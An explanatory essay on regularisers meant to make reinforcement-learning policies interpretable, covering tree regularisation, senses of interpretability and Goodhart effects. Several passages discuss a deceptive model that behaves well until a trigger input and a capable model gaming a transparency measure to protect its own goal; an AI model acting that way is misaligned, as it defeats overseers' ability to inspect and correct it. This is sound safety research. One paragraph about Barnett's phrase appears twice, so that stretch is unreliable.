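# Regularisers for interpretable decision-making in reinforcement learning

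## What a regulariser is, and what "interpretable" can mean

A regulariser is a term in a training objective that penalises or rewards some property of the learner other than success at the task. Engineers mostly use regularisers to help a model perform well on new data or to keep an agent exploring while it learns. A regulariser for interpretability would favour solutions whose decisions people can follow over others that do the task about equally well. There is no generally accepted definition of such a term for agents in complex environments, partly because "interpretable" has several meanings, and a term that improves interpretability in one sense may not improve it in the others.

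### The regularised objective

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the positions of pieces on a board or the readings from a robot's sensors), picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The action also affects which state comes next. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that it picks action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

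Training aims at a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach it sooner.

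A policy also determines which states the agent sees, whereas a program that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy's state distribution as how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. If an agent learns to turn left at the first junction, it stops seeing whatever lies to the right, and its state distribution changes.

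Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy and Ω(π) for a penalty on some other property. The regularised objective is then:

maximise J(π) − λΩ(π)

The weight λ sets how much return is worth giving up to reduce the penalty by one unit. Suppose one policy earns a return of 100 with a penalty of 40, and a plainer one earns 95 with a penalty of 10. At λ = 0.1 the scores are 96 and 94, so the first policy is preferred. At λ = 0.2 they are 92 and 93, and training should settle on the plainer policy, whose return is 5 lower. A hard constraint is a similar method that rules out every policy whose Ω exceeds some limit and leaves the return unchanged.

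### L1, L2 and entropy

The familiar regularisers fit this form. An L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, Ω = Σw², and keeps all the weights small. An L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, Ω = Σ|w|, and tends to drive many weights to exactly zero. Engineers use both to reduce overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

Entropy regularisation works on the action probabilities. The entropy of a policy in a given state, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when it picks among all actions evenly. Adding λH to the reward (so that Ω is the negative of entropy) encourages exploration. The best policy under this bonus is a softmax, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) is the regularised long-run value of taking that action (*Statistical analysis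 of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A larger λ makes the agent more random.

*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested these terms with four training algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, most of which involve teaching a body to walk or run. L2 clearly raised the return in 53% of the combinations of algorithm and task, and L1 and entropy did so in 44% each. The entropy bonus has worked less well for language models. *TRE* (2026) cites findings that it has negligible effects there or even lowers performance, and *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that a small weight barely produces exploration while a large one destabilises training. People still struggle to set λ for the entropy bonus in a new setting, even though the bonus has an exact formula and dates from 1991, so λ is unlikely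 to be easier to set for a penalty on something as vague as incomprehensibility.

None of these comparisons is about whether a person can understand the result. L1 comes closest, since a linear formula with most of its coefficients at zero is shorter and easier to check, but a network with a million weights still has 500,000 left after half are removed. If anything, an entropy bonus makes an agent's actions harder to predict.

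### What the penalty could measure

If a network steers a delivery robot through a hospital, Ω could score the network's weights, as L1 and L2 do. It could also score the internal computation, meaning the activity inside the network as it processes a sensor reading and how one part affects another. Alternatively, Ω could score only the input-output rule, which maps sensor readings to steering commands, or the visible behaviour, meaning the routes the robot takes. If the controller is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, Ω could score that text, called the chain of thought.

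An agent's weights, input-output rule, observed behaviour and chain of thought are distinct. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the input-output rule. Two robots can take identical routes every ordinary day even though they would act differently in a fire, which neither has encountered. A chain of thought can read smoothly but omit the factor that determined the action.

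*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives two cases from language models. In the first, a model analysed pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence (p = 0.051) of a link between the written step and the computation. But a jury of three other language models, which had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, agreed with human experts on only 42% of the analyses, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". In the second case, a monitor could tell whether a hint that invoked an authority had changed a model's answer,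 though a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. Neither case gives much reason to hope that penalising the text will make the computation more interpretable, or that penalising the computation will do the same for the text.

### Senses of "interpretable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" had no agreed technical meaning and classified the ways researchers used it. His strictest sense is simulatability, meaning that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the model's output in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning method, for instance whether it provably converges. *Interpretable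 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the same three headings and still calls interpretability ill-defined.

Whether a model is simulatable depends on its size and not just its type. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through yes-or-no questions, is the usual example of a readable model, but a full tree twenty questions deep has over a million endpoints. A person could follow any single decision in twenty steps but could not survey the whole tree. Lipton notes this difference between a model's size and the work of running it, and concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, though human limits keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude.

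Lipton had supervised learning in mind, where a model maps one input to one answer. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a whole reinforcement-learning agent would be simulatable only if its inputs, its account of the rewards and its decision procedure were all simple, which practical problems rarely allow. The survey instead assesses the components separately. For example, an opaque vision system might feed a short, readable decision rule.

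Defining interpretability as simulatability also means that no system that performs above human level can count as interpretable, as Barnett (2019) points out in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. A person who can work through a model's procedure in reasonable time and reach the same answers can perform as well as the model. Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by exploring many possible continuations and favouring the moves that turn out well. No player can do that during a game, yet programmers understand the algorithm well.

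Barnett therefore split the idea in two. Decision simulatability means that a person can step through what the algorithm does and arrive at the same output for any input. Theory simulatability means that a person who has studied the algorithm for a few hours can then run it without the source, using only a pen and blank paper, however long that takes. Tree search meets the second definition, but an ordinary neural network does not, because nobody can memorise the weights and studying them for hours does not reveal how the network decides.

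Commenters on the post attacked the distinction. One argued that any program can be run on paper given enough time, so the real difference is compressibility, because the rules of tree search are short and those of an image classifier are not. The discussion led to a candidate measure, Kt complexity, which is the minimum of program length plus the logarithm of running time over all programs that produce the output. Others observed that large decision trees also fail the pen-and-paper test, since nobody can remember thousands of questions, and Barnett agreed. Another objection was that someone who knew the training data, the training algorithm and the random starting values could in principle rebuild the whole network by hand. Barnett replied that this makes the training procedure transparent but leaves the model as obscure as before. A further objection was that training might find a radically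 simple method that no human had thought of, which would be both superhuman and simulatable.

Barnett ended by saying he had not meant the definition to be precise, and offered "practically simulatable" as a better phrase. I think the objections weaken the definition more than the intuition behind it.

Barnett ended by saying that he had not meant the definition to be precise, and suggested "practically simulatable" as a better phrase. These objections weaken his definition more than the intuition behind it. Theory simulatability also has a limitation, since a person who knows how tree search works still cannot say why it chose a particular move without carrying out the search. Barnett accepts this because, he argues, knowing the reasons behind single decisions matters less for safety than knowing that the system is not following some harmful way of thinking.

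People can also understand an agent just by watching what it does. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls motion predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who does not know the goal can quickly infer it. If a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand cup of two, a straight reach is predictable, but swinging out to the right is more legible because the observer can rule out the other cup sooner. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) expresses legibility as the probability that an observer assigns to a goal after seeing part of the agent's path. This probability is calculated with Bayes' rule from how likely that path would be under each possible goal. Since the observer needs to see only the agent's behaviour, an agent controlled by a wholly opaque network can still move legibly.

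Work on language models uses the same word for the readability of text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score legibility from 0 to 4 according to whether a person with the user's language skills can follow a chain of thought without outside help. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. A separate coverage score measures whether the text contains all the steps a reader needs to reach the answer. Neither score measures whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence of legibility but define it differently.

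The most demanding sense of "interpretable" is that people understand the network's mechanism. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the features, circuits and learned algorithms that produce a trained network's behaviour. A researcher might know which group of units detects an obstacle and how it affects the steering, without being able to run the whole network by hand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and reliant on human judgement. This makes its methods hard to use in a regulariser, which needs a number that a computer can calculate repeatedly during training.

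### Built in, or explained afterwards

A model can be intrinsically interpretable because of how it is built, or it can be explained post hoc, using a method that leaves the finished model unchanged. The intrinsic examples in *TREX* (2026) are decision trees and policies written as short programs. Its post-hoc examples include counterfactual methods, which explain a choice by modelling what would have happened otherwise. Post-hoc methods don't reduce the model's performance, but they can mislead. Lipton describes a system in which one model learned to act and another learned to describe the first model's strategy in words. The second model trained on human players' explanations, so its output could sound plausible whatever had driven the first model's choice.

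A regulariser falls somewhere between the two approaches. It changes the model during training, but the result is usually still a neural network, and people may need post-hoc tools to read it. Barnett saw this middle ground as the attraction because designers would not have to build a model from readable parts or try to decipher whatever training happened to produce.

### Training for transparency as a safety proposal

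Lipton had already listed regularisers that induce sparsity among the ways to bring formal objectives closer to real ones, and *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) names "crafted regularization terms" as a way to increase simulatability. Barnett applied the idea to AI safety, describing regularisation as a way to express a preference for models in some region of model space, the space of all possible weight settings. An L2 penalty favours models near the origin, and he treats whether those models also generalise better as secondary. A regulariser could also favour interpretable models, if someone could define which region they occupy. He suggested taking an algorithm that people already understand and penalising a network to the extent that the algorithm fails to approximate it. Tree regularisation does this with decision trees. Barnett did not endorse tree regularisation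 as a safety strategy, but he hoped for some penalty that would make networks easier to inspect when something goes wrong.

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, came to the idea from another problem, that of guaranteeing that a model will never behave unacceptably after release, even in situations its trainers cannot create. A deceptive model might behave well until it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has publicly factored. No test could include that input, so an overseer would have to look inside the model, and Hubinger called transparency the core problem. He named three ways to achieve it: inspecting the trained model with tools, giving the model an incentive during training to be as transparent as possible, and choosing an architecture that is more transparent from the outset.

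Hubinger expected to need some combination of architecture, inspection and training. In one of his sketches, the model has separate parts for its picture of the world, its search procedure and its objective. Inspection checks that each part holds only what it should, and training rewards the model for being transparent to that inspection, so the inspection tool in effect supplies Ω. Hubinger left open which tool could do this. The choice matters a great deal because training might produce a model that passes the tool's checks without being any easier to understand.

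*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on catastrophic risks from AI, suggests that good metrics of transparency or explainability might serve as objectives that guide or constrain training. It offers no finished metric but points to candidates from psychology. People tend to prefer explanations that are simple and that they can reuse for later predictions and interventions, and designers could write those preferences into an objective function. But ARCHES distinguishes what people instinctively prefer in an explanation from what improves their judgement. It warns that designers who optimise explanations merely to convince are in effect training the system to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake.

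## Why sequential decisions are hard to regularise, and what a good regulariser must do

When a model makes one prediction at a time, designers can add an interpretability penalty to its loss, which measures its errors on recorded examples. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) stress in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that the right penalty depends on the field. It might count the variables a model uses for a table of medical records, or measure departures from a known law in physics. Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition of interpretability can be found, and advise designers to include whatever measure helps with the problem at hand.

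A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed set of examples to learn from. It collects its own by acting, and its rewards may arrive long after the actions that earned them. Rudin and colleagues give both as reasons why interpretability is generally harder in reinforcement learning.

### Averages over changing states

Many natural penalties are averages over the states an agent visits. One example is the average number of yes-or-no questions a person must answer to work out the agent's next action. Suppose a hospital robot's rule takes 2 questions in the corridors and 10 in a crowded ward, and the robot spends half its time in each, so the average is 6. If training leads the robot to spend only a tenth of its time in the ward, the average falls to 2.8. But the rule for the ward is as long as before, and a nurse there will find the robot just as hard to predict. The penalty also gives the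 robot a reason to avoid the ward, even if patients there are waiting for medicine.

Designers could fix a list of states in advance, but they would have to choose the right ones. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, show how much this choice can matter. They fitted simpler policies, such as decision trees and linear formulas, to imitate neural networks that already performed well. One method, behavioural cloning, copies the network's actions in the states that the network visits. Another, DAgger, runs the simpler policy and trains it on the actions the network would take in the states that the simpler policy reaches. DAgger produced better policies on classic control problems and simulated robots, probably because an imperfect copy soon reaches states that the network never visits.

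Policies that act identically in every state they visit can still differ in how they use their inputs. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy the same optimal driver in a simulated taxi world, by pure imitation without a reward, varying only the random starting weights. Using a model checker, a program that works out every state a policy can reach and with what probability, they found that 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically on a task of five jobs. Many of these 82 still differed in which inputs affected their output most, though the rankings the paper prints are fairly similar, with fuel second in some and third in others.

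Gross and colleagues then lengthened the task for five networks that had behaved identically on five jobs. With seven jobs, the networks' chances of finishing were 100%, 94%, 18%, zero and zero. Any penalty on behaviour over five jobs would have been the same for all five networks. Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations of such policies are underdetermined, since different explanations fit the same behaviour equally well.

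### Reasons and plans that span many steps

The reason for an action may lie far in the future. Suppose a delivery robot with 55% of its battery left turns away from its destination and heads for the charger, because the east wing, which it will reach in half an hour, has nowhere to recharge. A short rule could reproduce the turn exactly: if the parcel is for the east wing and the battery is below 60%, go to the charger. The rule would incur only a small penalty for length, but it leaves out the reason for the turn, which is that the robot can't recharge in the east wing. Rudin and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can design interpretable models whose explanations capture the longer-term consequences of actions.

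Conversely, each step can be clear even when the plan is not. A warehouse robot might store a number for every junction and always move to the neighbouring junction with the lowest number. Anyone can check a single move in seconds, but they would have to trace the entire route to find out whether the robot will block the fire exit at noon.

Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) counted 176 works that explain the policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions. Kohler and colleagues point out that an operator might have to reread a policy at every step until the task ends. They tried adding up computing time over whole episodes instead of measuring it per step, and found the same trade-offs between simplicity and return. But the choice of measure could matter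 more during training, because an agent can lower a per-step average by staying in states where its rule is short, and can lower a per-episode total by ending the episode early.

### Inputs without names

A short rule is of little use if nobody can say what it refers to. The rule "If pixel 3,412 is brighter than 90, move left" tests only one pixel, but in a video game that pixel might show the ball in one frame and the background in the next. Rudin and colleagues make the same point about photographs, noting that few people would call an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. Sparsity is a reasonable measure of interpretability for medical records, where every column has a meaning, but a poor one for images.

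Kohler and colleagues avoided the problem in their Atari experiments by using versions of the games that supply facts about objects instead of pixels. These versions describe Pong with 20 numbers and Seaquest with 180. A robot with a camera would need a vision system to produce such numbers, and that system is usually an opaque network. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* notes that a simple model on top of complicated engineered features still fails Lipton's test of decomposability, which requires inputs that people can understand.

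### Effects on exploration

A penalty can also stop an agent from discovering the behaviour its designers want. Suppose a robot can earn 1 by delivering letters to the front desk, using a rule with one question, or 10 by fetching parcels from the basement, using a rule with five. If the penalty λ is 0.5 per question, the scores are 0.5 and 7.5, so the regularised objective favours the basement. But while the robot is still learning its way around the basement, it finds no parcels and scores −2.5, which is 3 less than it would get by delivering letters. Without the penalty, the gap would be only 1. Because the penalty widens this gap, training that makes small improvements may never reach the best policy.

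One remedy is to train without the penalty at first and raise λ later, but by then the network may have settled on a tangled solution that it cannot simplify without losing return in the process. Kirk, Dorner and Gavenčiak say that people who build interpretability tools for reinforcement learning must keep this path-dependence in mind. They also suggest that interpretability methods could put a regularising pressure on training even if no human saw the output.

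### Three routes across a grid

A small example shows how reasonable measures can disagree. On a 5×5 grid with columns (x) and rows (y) numbered from 0 to 4, an agent starts at (0,0) and has to reach (4,4), moving one square right or up at a time. Every direct route takes 8 steps and earns the same return. An observer assumes that the agent will take a direct route but thinks it may be heading for the bottom-right corner, (4,0).

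Policy P goes right four times and then up four times. Q goes up first and then right. R alternates, starting with a move to the right, so x and y never differ by more than one. We then fit a decision tree to each policy on the eight squares where it chooses a move, allowing only splits that compare one coordinate with a number.

| Policy | Route | Questions per decision | Step at which the goal becomes clear |
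| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | right, then up | 1 | 5 |
| Q | up, then right | 1 | 1 |
| R | alternating | 3 | 2 |

The question "is x less than 4?" determines every move in P, and "is y less than 4?" determines every move in Q. R is harder to represent as a tree because each question can only split the route into an earlier part and a later part. Since R's moves alternate, the tree has to separate all eight squares, which takes three questions per square. Yet one sentence describes R: "If x equals y, go right; otherwise, go up." R would need two questions if the tree could test whether a coordinate is odd or even, and only one if it could compare x with y, so the score depends on which questions the designer allows.

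To the observer, an agent that follows P seems to be heading for (4,0) until it turns upwards at step 5. Q rules out (4,0) with its first move, and R does so with its second. A penalty on how long the observer remains unsure therefore ranks Q first, R second and P last, while a penalty on tree size ranks P and Q equally and R last. If the observer thinks the top left-hand corner, (0,4), might also be the goal, Q stays ambiguous until step 5 too, and R becomes the most legible policy even though it has the largest tree.

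R's one-sentence description has another weakness. A different sentence, "If x is greater than y go up, otherwise go right", gives the same moves on all eight visited squares but can give different moves elsewhere. If something knocks the agent off course to (1,3), R's description sends it up to (1,4), where it stays stuck against the top edge, while the alternative sends it right and it still reaches the goal. Fitting a tree or sentence only to the visited states therefore does not determine what happens in other states.

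### What a good regulariser must do

The essay *Transparency Trichotomy* builds on Hubinger's three ways of making a model transparent and proposes three criteria for comparing them. Scalability is how easily a method handles more parameters, data and computing power. Gameability is how much a tool loses its value once something optimises against it. Quality is the level and type of understanding people get from the tool.

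The essay's assessment of training for transparency on these criteria is mixed. A penalty should scale well if it does not depend on the model's size, although it might become impractical if its gradient (the direction in which to adjust each weight) is hard to compute. The method does worse on quality. The essay argues that people have to design the measure and that it must be differentiable, meaning that it has such a gradient, so it will probably be simple and reveal only whether the model has a few broad properties. Reinforcement learning relaxes the second requirement because an agent can learn from any score used as a reward, but the signal is noisier and designers would still have to invent the score.

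Barnett argued that transparency regularisation was promising for AI safety, and he had three requirements in mind for the technique. It should add little computation, because developers are tempted to skip safety measures that add a lot. It should not require a model of how humans think, since such a model would itself be a black box and human thinking is expensive to obtain for experiments. People should also be able to explain the technique without appealing to another black box, which rules out some shortcuts, such as training a second network to judge how understandable the first one is.

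Sequential decisions call for four further criteria, one of which is fidelity. If a penalty works through a simple stand-in for the policy, the stand-in should choose the same actions as the policy. The grid shows that counting matching actions is not enough to test this. The single question "is x less than 4?", which describes P, also gives 5 of R's 8 moves, and an agent that follows it reaches the goal. "Is x less than 1?" also gives 5 of the 8, but an agent that follows it gets stuck at (1,4). A good test of fidelity would therefore let the stand-in run on its own. Saulières describes a similar proposal by Rosenfeld to compare the performance of an opaque model with that of its simpler substitute.

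The second is validity with real people: a better score should go with better human understanding. *ReShap* (2026) tests this directly. Participants see situations from Atari games together with a readable version of the agent's policy, and predict which action the agent would take. In another task, they watch clips of the original and readable policies and rate their trust in each one's decisions on a five-point scale. The first task is the better guide for a regulariser, because people who understand a policy may rightly distrust it. As Rudin and colleagues argue, an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it.

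The third criterion is that a regulariser should cover whole episodes, as the charger and warehouse examples illustrate. The last is that it should reduce performance as little as possible. Rudin and colleagues say that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and that being able to troubleshoot a model often makes it more accurate. But they accept that accuracy almost always falls when a model is made sparse enough, especially if the model is extremely small. Designers may well run into that trade-off, since sparsity is among the easiest penalties to compute.

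### Gaming and Goodhart's law

The danger that *Transparency Trichotomy* calls gameability is a case of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to monetary policy, where Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

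Tree size could fail in this way even if the agent has no intent. An agent in the grid that always moves right needs a tree with no questions, and spends the episode against the wall. It would score better than P, Q and R if λ were large enough. Designers would notice that failure because the return would collapse. They could more easily miss a robot that avoids the ward, or one that idles in an easy corridor, which lowers its average.

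How much harm optimisation does depends on the proxy's errors, meaning the differences between the proxy and the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which a designer selects candidates with high proxy scores and then looks at how well they meet the true goal. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the highest scorers are mostly good and optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, the highest scorers are increasingly those with the largest errors. Selection then becomes useless, and in the worst case the true goal declines as the proxy rises. Finding out which case applies to tree size would require an independent measure of human understanding across many policies, including the strange ones that only heavy optimisation would produce.

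*Transparency Trichotomy* distinguishes two sources of this pressure. One is training itself, which adjusts the weights to improve the score. The other is a sufficiently capable model, which might pursue a goal of its own and deliberately keep its score high so that training does not change that goal. The essay says the second pressure would probably be stronger if it occurred, but leaves open how easily a model could exert it. To reduce the pressure from training, it suggests measures that are relatively easy to satisfy, such as the presence or absence of a broad property, so that training is less likely to find odd ways to raise the score.

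### Where the criteria conflict

It is hard to design a regulariser that reflects what people find interpretable, is quick to compute and, as Barnett wants, does without human models. Training scores a policy repeatedly, and nobody can run a user study each time. Kohler and colleagues look for substitutes because user studies take time, need varied participants and must meet ethical requirements. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrite every policy as plain Python code that performs one operation after another.

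The two substitutes, computing time and program size, can rank models differently. Decision trees are simpler than neural networks by computing time, which matches the findings of user studies, but a network can be simpler by program size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues treat this as a success because Lipton had predicted such a difference between following one decision and reading a whole model. It complicates the design of a regulariser, because the designer has to decide numerically how much each kind of reading matters.

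Fidelity also conflicts with simplicity. On the grid, the best one-question tree matches 5 of R's 8 moves, the best tree with two questions per decision matches 6, and only the full tree matches all 8. A designer can choose a small tree or a faithful one, or train the agent to follow P or Q instead, in which case the penalty changes the agent's behaviour as well as its description. That change doesn't reduce performance here, but it might elsewhere. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that requiring an agent's behaviour to be explainable might prevent some actions that would otherwise baffle people. The same requirement would rule out good moves that nobody can explain yet.

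### Many good policies, perhaps a readable one

The best argument that a regulariser could succeed without greatly reducing performance comes from the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do almost as well as the best one. Rudin and colleagues define it as every model f in a class for which Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε, where f* is the best model and ε is an increase in loss too small to matter.

Rudin and colleagues draw their argument from work by Semenova and colleagues. Suppose the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one is large enough to contain a ball of complicated functions, meaning one function and everything close to it. Suppose also that simple functions can approximate complicated ones closely, as decision trees can approximate polynomials. Then some simple function must lie inside the ball, so it performs almost as well as the best model. As a rule of thumb,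 Rudin and colleagues suggest that the set is probably large if many different learning algorithms perform about equally well on a problem. The argument shows only that a simple model exists, and Rudin and colleagues call it "perhaps more interpretable", since simplicity does not guarantee understanding.

Policies give some extra reason to hope for an interpretable solution, because an agent can often earn the same return by quite different routes. The grid gives a regulariser 70 direct routes from corner to corner to choose from, all with the same return, and exactly two of them (P and Q) need only one question per decision.

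The approximation step is less secure. On a fixed set of examples, a simple model that disagrees with a complicated one 1% of the time loses little accuracy. But an agent that makes a wrong move 1% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. A wrong move hardly matters in an open room, but beside a staircase it can end the episode. Two policies that nearly always choose the same action can therefore earn very different returns, so the ball of near-optimal policies may be much smaller than the argument requires.

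*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) studies mazes with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions, where each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal. It proves that every such maze has an optimal policy that is a decision tree of depth O(log k + 2^d). In a two-dimensional maze, the number of tests per decision therefore grows at most logarithmically with the number of obstacles.

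The proof for a flat maze begins by extending the sides of every obstacle, and the row and column of the goal, into lines across the whole maze. These lines divide it into rectangles, and the agent can move freely within any rectangle that is clear of obstacles. Mansour and colleagues show that any shortest path can leave each rectangle at a corner without getting longer. The tree therefore finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines. For each of the rectangle's corners, at most four, it then adds the agent's distance from the corner to the stored distance from the corner to the goal, and it picks the corner with the smallest total.

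With 100 obstacles, a person would need about 19 questions to find the next move. The lines would also create about 40,000 rectangles, so nobody could take in the whole tree. The stored distances, like the numbers in the warehouse, summarise a long route without showing it. Kohler and colleagues criticise the result on similar grounds, asking how anyone can know that these trees are interpretable. The trees' questions use formulas, and user studies have found plain trees easier to understand than trees with formulas. Mansour and colleagues proved that short decision procedures need not reduce the return in mazes. They leave open whether this extends to other problems.

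Experiments on other tasks give mixed results. Kohler and colleagues produced roughly 40,000 simplified policies and found that those for landing a simulated spacecraft could become simpler up to a point without losing return. Only policies with some minimum level of simplicity could solve Pong. The best compromise between simplicity and return was a small neural network for the spacecraft and a tree for Pong, and no simplified policy solved Seaquest. Seaquest may have no readable solution, or these experiments may have missed it, since they used imitation and kept the trees and networks small. Rudin and colleagues had asked for a simple test that would tell designers whether a good interpretable policy exists before they look for one. The rule of thumb for Rashomon sets does not obviously provide such a test, because reinforcement-learning systems are hard to train and similar policies can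 get very different returns.

### Optimising without a definition

The first commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy* makes a more basic objection, that nobody knows what "understanding a model" means robustly enough to put optimisation pressure on it with confidence. If so, no measure available for training can establish that a system is understandable enough to rule out bad behaviour. The commenter gives the example of tree regularisation, whose measure Alex Flint had already criticised, and concludes, "Use a proxy, get goodharted." The reply concedes that the essay makes almost no progress on this hard problem, but maintains that how researchers arrive at an understandable model affects what type of understanding they should look for.

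Rudin and colleagues would probably be less troubled, because they don't ask for a general definition. A bank that must give reasons for refusing loans can limit the number of variables, show the result to its staff and revise the penalty if they find it confusing. The commenter wants assurance about untested situations, perhaps in a model that behaves well only during training. A rough measure can help the bank, which can check its results, but still be too weak to provide that assurance. Agents in complex environments tend to be closer to the commenter's case, since they keep reaching new states. People also disagree about whether designers should try to guess the right penalty in advance.

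### Verdicts from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues made interpretable reinforcement learning the last of their ten grand challenges. They knew of no general, well-performing method for deep reinforcement learning that made an agent's actions or intent transparent. Most progress had come from post-hoc explanations, which they considered often incorrect or incomplete. One approach produced policies as readable programs, but the programs performed slightly worse than the neural networks they explained and could not work directly from images. Rudin and colleagues left open which constraints would yield an accurate and interpretable policy, when such a policy exists, and whether people could simplify or interpret the state space.

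Researchers have since produced many more methods but have not agreed on how to judge them. The October 2026 version of Saulières's survey reviews over 250 papers, with a cutoff of 2024. It lists 54 works on policies that are understandable by design, including 12 that use rules and 10 that use decision trees, though some of the others aimed mainly at performance. Of the 238 papers squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 compared their explanations with those of other methods, and only 55 ran a user study. Saulières calls the lack of a unified way to compare methods one of the field's shortcomings. Kohler and colleagues similarly wrote in 2025 that policy interpretability has no clear definition or metric, and that claims about it therefore depend on the definition a researcher picks.

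## Penalising networks that a short decision tree cannot imitate

Tree regularisation trains a neural network to be more simulatable by penalising the average number of yes-or-no questions a person would have to answer to reproduce the network's outputs with a decision tree. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on prediction tasks in medicine and speech, none of which involves reinforcement learning.

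### How the penalty works

Consider a network that predicts from a patient's measurements whether the patient needs a ventilator. To calculate Ω, a program runs the network on a reference set of inputs, taken from its training examples, and records a yes or no for each. The program then fits a decision tree to those answers, so the tree learns to copy the network whether or not the network is right about the patients. Next, it prunes the tree, working up from the endpoints (called leaves) and deleting any node whose removal reduces the error on a separate set of examples. Finally, it counts the questions that each reference input passes through on its way to a leaf. The average of these counts, the average path length, is the penalty:

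Ω(W) = (1/N) Σ PathLength(tree fitted to network W, xₙ)

Here W stands for the network's weights and xₙ for the nth of the N reference inputs. Training minimises the prediction error plus λΩ(W).

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 patients. The tree's first question settles 600 cases, its second settles 300, and its third divides the last 100 into groups of 90 and 10. The average path length is (600 × 1 + 300 × 2 + 100 × 3) / 1,000 = 1.5. If the network treats the group of 10 in a complicated way, the tree might need five more questions there. The number of questions in the tree would rise from 3 to 8, but the average path length would rise by at most 0.05. Wu and colleagues preferred the average to the total number of questions because they did not want to penalise an accurate network heavily for using complicated logic on a few outliers.

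The drawback is that rare behaviour adds almost nothing to the penalty. The tree-fitting program also has a minimum leaf size, which Wu and colleagues set at 1,000 examples for the medical tasks and 5,000 for speech. If a network did something strange in only 500 of the examples, the tree could not have a separate leaf for them, and Ω might not change at all. A model like the one in Hubinger's example, which misbehaves only on one particular input, could have a very low penalty.

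### A second network to estimate the penalty

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which uses the gradient of Ω, or how much Ω changes when each weight changes slightly. A tiny change usually leaves every yes-or-no answer the same, so the tree stays the same and the gradient is zero. A change large enough to flip an answer may alter the tree's shape and make Ω jump, which doesn't give a usable gradient either.

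Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network, called the surrogate, to estimate Ω. It takes all the first network's weights as input and outputs a predicted average path length, Ω̂. Because the surrogate is a neural network, it has a gradient, which training uses in place of the one Ω lacks.

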